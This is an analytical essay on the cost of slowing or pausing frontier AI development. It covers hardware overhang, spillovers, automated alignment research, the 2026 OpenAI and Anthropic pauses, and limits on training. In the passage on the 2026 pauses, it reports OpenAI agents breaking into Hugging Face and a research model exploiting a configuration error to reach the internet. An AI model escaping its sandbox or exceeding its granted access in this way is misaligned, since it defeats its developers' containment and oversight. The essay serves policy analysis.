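
Safety lessons can pass between companies, as manufacturing skill did between chipmakers. The timing of Anthropic's review suggests that the company learned from OpenAI's disclosure to look for the problem. If developers share such findings quickly, each needs to learn less from its own accidents, which weakens the case for every developer to release early.

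### Hurrying protective capabilities first

Some AI abilities can lower risk, so a developer might speed those up and hold back others. OpenAI's *Our principles* argues that as models get better at hacking, developers need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This argument is strongest if attackers will soon have similar tools anyway, which OpenAI expects.

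A head start helps only if defenders use it to repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find many flaws, and defenders fix 20% of the remaining ones each month. After three months 51% are left, and after six months 26%. Finding flaws faster would not help much if testing and installing repairs took most of the time.

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for an attacker, who may need only one unrepaired flaw. Giving defenders early access to an existing model is therefore easier to justify than hurrying to build a stronger one. Building the stronger model sooner also means that rivals or thieves can obtain its abilities sooner, so the defenders' head start may be no longer.

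Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, is another candidate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and others, tested AI agents that devise training methods and data to correct a model's faults. The agents tried to correct ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery, without reducing the model's general ability.

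The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, without the chance to revise it after seeing results. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones, but the comparison does not measure how well the researchers would have done with repeated attempts. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not help.

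Once a failure is measurable, this kind of safety progress depends on computation and good tests and doesn't need public users. Using a model can still lead to new tests, as when OpenAI built some from failures during its internal trial. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The experiment also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

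*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more basic objection that automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, because much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. Developers would then believe that a dangerous model was safe. Success on ten measurable failures does not answer this objection, which concerns errors that have no reliable measure.

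An agent that can invent training methods that improve a model's honesty score can probably also invent ones that improve its programming score. Accelerating automated alignment research may therefore speed up AI development in general, unless the developer restricts what the agents work on.

Developers may also respond to better safety by taking more risks. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a state's most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed. The state that is behind can hold back when that chance is slightly above 17%, but when it falls slightly below, both states deploy their most powerful versions and the overall risk of disaster rises. Larger safety improvements do reduce the overall risk, so the example supports combining protective research with limits on deployment rather than avoiding the research.

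## What would slowing down or pausing cost?

A twelve-month pause could leave AI between zero and about 16 months behind where it would otherwise have been, depending on what keeps improving during the pause. A developer that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals, but less if it can learn from them. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but the pauses were too short and limited to show which estimate is closest.

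### A twelve-month pause under four assumptions

Suppose every developer stops training and improving frontier models for twelve months. Before the pause, the computation used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year, so "effective computation" grew 15-fold a year. The setback from the pause is the number of months by which effective computation then trails its old path.

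If the inputs to AI progress follow a time trend, they keep improving during the pause. Chipmakers build faster chips, data centres grow, and developers can restart with five times as much computation as they had before. If algorithms also improved at their old rate, perhaps because universities kept publishing, the first new models would be as capable as if there had been no pause. If algorithms stood still, effective computation would be a third of what it would have been. At 15-fold growth a year, that is a delay of ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years, or about five months.

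The potential for a jump that builds up during a pause is called a hardware overhang. It reduces the progress lost to a pause but also makes the pause less useful for safety. AI would make much of a year's progress in a short time afterward, so safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability before the next one arrived.

If progress follows experience, developers gain nothing during the pause and all later progress comes twelve months late. This assumes that they restart at their old level of activity. If they could restart at five times that level because chips had kept accumulating, a year after restarting they would have 84% of the experience they would have had without the pause. They would be little more than a month behind.

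Forgetting makes the delay longer. At the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed, developers would keep 61% of their experience over the year. If their experience then grew fivefold a year, they would need almost four months to regain what they had lost, making the total delay nearly 16 months. That is probably too pessimistic for AI, since developers would still have their code, records and trained models. Most of the extra delay would also fade within a year if the lost skill didn't slow their work.

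Now suppose only one of two equal firms pauses. Both start the year with 1 unit of experience from their own work, and the rival's grows to 5 by the end. At a spillover rate of s, the pausing firm ends with 1 + 5s units of effective experience and the rival with 5 + s.

| Spillover rate | Pausing firm's experience relative to rival's | Approximate time behind rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12 months |
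| 0.3 (memory chips) | 47% | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 93% | Less than 1 month |

If only one firm pauses, its rival also slows slightly because the rival has less to copy. At a spillover rate of 0.3, the rival ends the year with 5.3 units, instead of 6.5 if both firms had kept working.

Slowing down would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, permanently setting AI progress back twelve months would delay all of those cures by a year. A pause followed by full catch-up would delay only the cures that would have arrived during the pause or soon afterward.

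### Has another technology jumped after a pause?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 AI Impacts study, Heninger looked for past cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving. An overhang would show up as unusually fast growth once the pause ended.

He used two sources. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record both cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies. In total he examined several hundred graphs, looking for a clear trend, a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. When he found that pattern, he looked for its cause.

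The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Someone set a new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, almost reaching the 1920–40 trend, before progress paused again.

Engines had kept improving during the gap because air forces wanted better aircraft. Even so, the catch-up did not begin until 18 years after the war ended. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, and few people were willing to spend much on the record. Heninger suggests that someone would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

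Other graphs had the right shape, but because of the technology itself. Progress in optical cables slowed and then caught up with its trend, and the delay occurred because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work at once. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Heninger found no usable data on production costs for alcohol, which seemed a promising case because the United States banned it in 1920 and legalized it again in 1933. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

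Heninger concludes that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and he offers three tentative explanations. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After a temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, scientists adopted strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people, who may not return. Finally, a ban can slow progress in the input itself, because the input loses one of its main customers.

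Heninger also points to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s before tighter safety rules raised its cost. Advocates of nuclear power hope looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper. If the 1960s trend had continued in the background despite the rules, loosening them should make reactors about a million times cheaper. Heninger admits the old trend would probably not have lasted that long, so the comparison mainly shows that even optimists don't expect an overhang.

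Heninger's search cannot show how often a pause leads to catch-up growth, because he started from graphs that looked like an overhang and did not count all the external pauses that could have produced one. Such pauses may be rare in this kind of data, which includes few large falls in output. Many of his graphs did show similar or slower growth after a pause, which is some evidence against overhang, but in most cases he did not establish why progress had paused.

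### Would chips keep improving?

A reader who commented on the study at AI Impacts argued that the bottleneck for AI may be computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. For many other technologies, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause.

Heninger gives a partial answer by looking at who the customers are. Racing cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts had no effect on engine development. AI is one of the main uses of graphics chips and the only use of Google's TPUs, so a ban on AI progress would weaken the incentive to improve them.

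Whether developers keep expanding their budgets during the pause matters because most of the growth in training computation comes from higher spending. If budgets stop growing but a dollar still buys 1.49 times as much computation after a year, training computation jumps 1.49-fold when the pause ends instead of fivefold. If algorithms also don't improve, developers end up ten months behind their old path instead of five.

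A narrower pause would reduce demand for chips much less. If developers stopped training frontier models but kept serving customers, they could use the spare chips to answer more requests. Demand for tokens exceeds supply, so the chips would probably not sit idle. After the pause, developers could move them back to training, though they would lose some revenue. An overhang is therefore more likely after a pause in training alone than after a ban on all AI progress.

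### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this in August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

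In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had barred internet access.

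Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow a particular incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said it would make up for some but not all of the delay.

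| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, products |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Security tests with AI agents |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | Smaller-scale research |

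*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts their competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But there is little sign so far that either company has fallen behind. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing during its summer pause, was later the strongest model in the *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* comparison.

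Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% on the day it announced that it would delay training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, although a one-day price change can have many causes. ABC News also cites METR's estimate that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. METR published this estimate before the announcement, so it does not show how the delay affected Anthropic's pace.

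These pauses would be hard to detect even in good data. When effective computation grows 15-fold a year, it grows by about 8% in 11 days and about 37% in six weeks. Those increases correspond to about half a point and two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. Ordinary differences between releases could easily hide such small effects.

The companies also chose what to stop and when. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. If the first commenter is right, Anthropic would lose little from the delay, and the delay would be weak evidence of how much a company would lose by stopping at a less convenient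 time.

The two developers also slowed down within months of each other, so neither is a steady benchmark for the other. Because their staff kept working and their chips stayed in use, the pauses tested neither forgetting nor overhang. Anthropic's delay had not ended by early December.

### Which limits slow which kind of progress?

A rule costs little progress if it restricts something that developers don't need in order to improve their models. The same rule can be expensive under one account of AI progress and cheap under another:

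| Limit | Slows progress most if |
|---|---|
| Releasing models to the public | Serving users teaches developers a lot |
| Size of training runs | Better algorithms depend on scale |
| Research into better methods | New ideas drive progress at any scale |
| Using new models for AI research | AI systems do much of the research |

Limits on release probably wouldn't directly slow research much, since developers seem to learn only modestly from serving users. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic had recently suspended general release of new frontier models. The main cost of that suspension is probably lost revenue, which leaves less money for chips. Limits on release also don't prevent accidents during internal testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

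A cap on the size of training runs has a stronger effect if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, developers under the cap could match within about two years what once took ten times as much computation. The proposal therefore also calls for a ban on research into better algorithms, though it describes such a ban as "normally a bad idea".

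If efficiency at a fixed scale doubles only every 13 months, the same tenfold gain takes 3.6 years. It could take much longer, since developers cannot repeat the switch to the Transformer. Forethought therefore sees less need to ban research if there is a hard cap on computation. But the cap would have to cover more than the final training run, because developers use most of their research computation on other work.

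A proposal called *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach. It would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work if the best methods depend on scale, because their advantages become easier to notice as runs get larger. Limits on research make more sense if progress comes mainly from ideas and better data that help even small models. But they are harder to enforce than limits on training runs, because small experiments are easier to hide.

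Anthropic has adopted a limit aimed at automated research. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new one is at research. If the new model would speed up their work by 20%, a 14-day wait loses 2.3 days of progress and a 90-day wait loses 15. If it would double their speed, the losses are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore delays progress most when self-improvement is strongest, which is also when the rule is most needed.

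Another option is to limit capability itself. Amodei wants the law to block models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved enough. Such a rule would apply whether a model's abilities came from scale, ideas or user data. But a developer may not know that a model will cross a threshold until after training it. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly safety work caught up.

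### One developer or all of them

A rule that binds every developer can still delay progress, but it removes the relative loss in the two-firm example, because both firms have the same experience when the pause ends. Removing that loss is the main reason a common rule makes much longer delays worthwhile in Gan's model. The companies also say they want common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards for the industry. A page from Fudan University describes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification, on the grounds that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

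A rule that covers only American companies would still leave them exposed to foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 12-month pause could erase the lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace. Their progress might slow, though, because some of it comes from copying American models, and there would be fewer new ones to copy.

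In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that this is an objection to a pause that leaves some countries out, and asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would apply even to that pause.

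A worldwide pause would still risk an overhang, since every developer could restart at once with more chips. Governments could reduce that risk by lifting the limits gradually. For example, if the available computation had grown fivefold, four 50% increases in the permitted size of training runs, one every three months, would spread the jump over most of a year.
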